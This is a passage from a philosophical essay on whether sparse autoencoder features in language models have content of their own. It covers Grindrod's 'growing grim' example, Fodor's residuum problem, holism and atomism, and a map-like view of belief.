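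An autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together, but this doesn't show that the features are parts of the activation's content. Grindrod makes the point with an analogy. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and we could recombine them to rebuild other words, but a column of ink isn't part of what a word means.

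The analogy works against that argument, but the case for features is stronger than the case for strips of paper. People can interpret many features, and steering with them changes a model's output in ways that fit the interpretation. Grindrod accepts that their interpretability supports the view, so he examines what the features are like.

Grindrod chose an unusually tidy example, the word "growing" from the start of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim". He analyzes it with a small autoencoder whose features anyone can inspect online. Only four features contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow" and activates at 45% of its maximum. The others respond to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body, and activate at between 8% and 15% of theirs. Together the four describe the word's role in the sentence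 quite well. But the first supplies nearly all of the meaning, and a definition wouldn't mention the word's ending or a nearby pronoun.

A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B looks no more basic, with features for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and pilots' credentials. Matryoshka training doesn't clearly help, since one feature in its most general group concerns a technique for compiling code.

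Grindrod also raises the residuum problem, which Jerry Fodor posed for definitions. Everything red is coloured, so *coloured* looks like part of the meaning of "red". The rest of the meaning should then be whatever we have to add to *coloured* to get *red*. But it is hard to think of an addition that doesn't already imply being coloured, which would make *coloured* redundant. Features make the problem worse because they come in degrees, and it isn't clear what "king" would mean with half as much *royal*.

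Possible-worlds semantics does supply a remainder: the set of things that are either red or not coloured at all. The coloured things in this set are exactly the red things. But the set also groups ripe tomatoes with panes of clear glass, so it is hardly the region of similar possibilities that Jackson requires. The two-neuron example has the same difficulty. Subtracting the direction for women's names from the activation for "Lily" leaves (0, 1), which none of the four names produces, and being able to do the subtraction doesn't give the result a meaning.

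Grindrod's argument has little bearing on whether features have truth conditions. A feature for salt could mean that the passage concerns salt without being part of any word's meaning, just as a sentence can be true without being part of a definition. Grindrod himself treats features as meaningful units on a par with words.

### Holism and atomism

Grindrod denies that these units are more basic than words. According to *atomism*, which Fodor defended, each meaningful item has its meaning independently of all the others. Grindrod thinks the flat list that an autoencoder produces suggests atomism, since it shows no relations between features. According to *holism*, relations among the items help determine what they mean. Grindrod and his co-authors had earlier argued that language models fit holism, because they place words with similar meanings close together. Two models with quite different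 activation spaces can represent a word in the same way if it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

Grindrod argues that features can join this network because similar features also lie close together. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the feature for Helen Keller is near the one for Jane Goodall. A network needs separate nodes, but there are infinitely many directions between any two features. He replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, so we can ignore most of the directions in between.

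This is a plausible account of similarity in meaning, but it can't provide truth conditions unless something also connects the network of neighbours to the world or to text. The network could stay the same while all of its contents changed, just as structure alone couldn't determine which square an Othello feature represented.

Holism also does not imply that single features lack content. Being a sister is a property of an individual woman, even though she has it only because of her relation to someone else. Similarly, a feature's content can belong to that feature even if it has that content because of its relations to other features.

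### Belief as a map

Frank Jackson and the philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell defend a view of belief that poses a more direct challenge. They think a person's beliefs are more like a map than a list of sentences. A map represents many things at once, and changing any part of it changes what the whole represents. But it has no basic units of representation. We could cut it into many different jigsaw puzzles, and no one set of pieces would be the correct one. If a language model is like this, its state as a whole may represent how things are even though no feature is a natural unit of content.

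A map of the town shows how much this view rules out. If the map shows the bridge as open and the tunnel as closed, it is accurate only in w₂. The half with the bridge is accurate in w₁ and w₂, and the half with the tunnel is accurate in w₂ and w₄. Each half has truth conditions, so the pieces can have content even though there is no correct way to cut the map. But they depend on the rest of the map, because we can't interpret either half without the key and the scale.

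Some of the map's content also has no mark of its own. The map shows how far the bridge is from the tunnel even if no mark stands for the distance. Similarly, a model could represent a fact through the relation between several features, and a list of active features would leave that fact out.

Jackson (2006), in *Seminar two*, gives another reason not to expect a separate part for every content. He suggests that the mind might have a single box whose state represents what we believe under one mapping and what we want under another, instead of the separate boxes for beliefs and desires that people often picture. Someone could then have both a belief and a desire without having a separate internal item for each. Jackson leaves the choice between the two pictures to neuroscience.

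The map-like view therefore counts against features being the *basic* bearers of content, but not against their having any. It fits very well with the fact that, in absorption, at least some values have to be read together. We can't tell what the general unit's inactivity on "Lily" implies without checking whether the "Lily" unit is active.

### Divisions without a unique decomposition

Features can have determinate content even if they depend on the seed, because different sets of features can support the same divisions of the possibilities. The set {Anna, Mary, Lily} is the same whether one unit picks it out or two units do so together. Likewise, the nine units for coloured shapes and the six units for colours and shapes support the same divisions. *Blue* is the union of the three blue combinations, and *blue square* is the intersection of *blue* and *square*. *Feature Superposition in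 Neural Networks* similarly notes that an autoencoder's list of features can differ from the list that generated the data and still describe the model correctly.

The reply works only if the two autoencoders' lists of units support the same divisions. If one autoencoder has a unit for "make sure" and the other has no counterpart, there may be no union or overlap of the other's units that gives the same division. The reply is also a better defense of the claim that the model's state has content than of the claim that any particular unit does. In the absorbing autoencoder, two units together have the content *woman's name*, and the general unit alone has at best a narrower content.

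With one unit for each of the four names, unions of units can produce every possible grouping, including Anna with Tom. It would be wrong to conclude that the model represents all of these groupings, because only those that make a difference to the model matter. A researcher could remove the direction for women's names from the activation on each name in turn and see whether the model becomes less likely to continue with "she". If the effect is the same for Anna, Mary and Lily, the model treats the three names alike, however many units an autoencoder uses to describe them.
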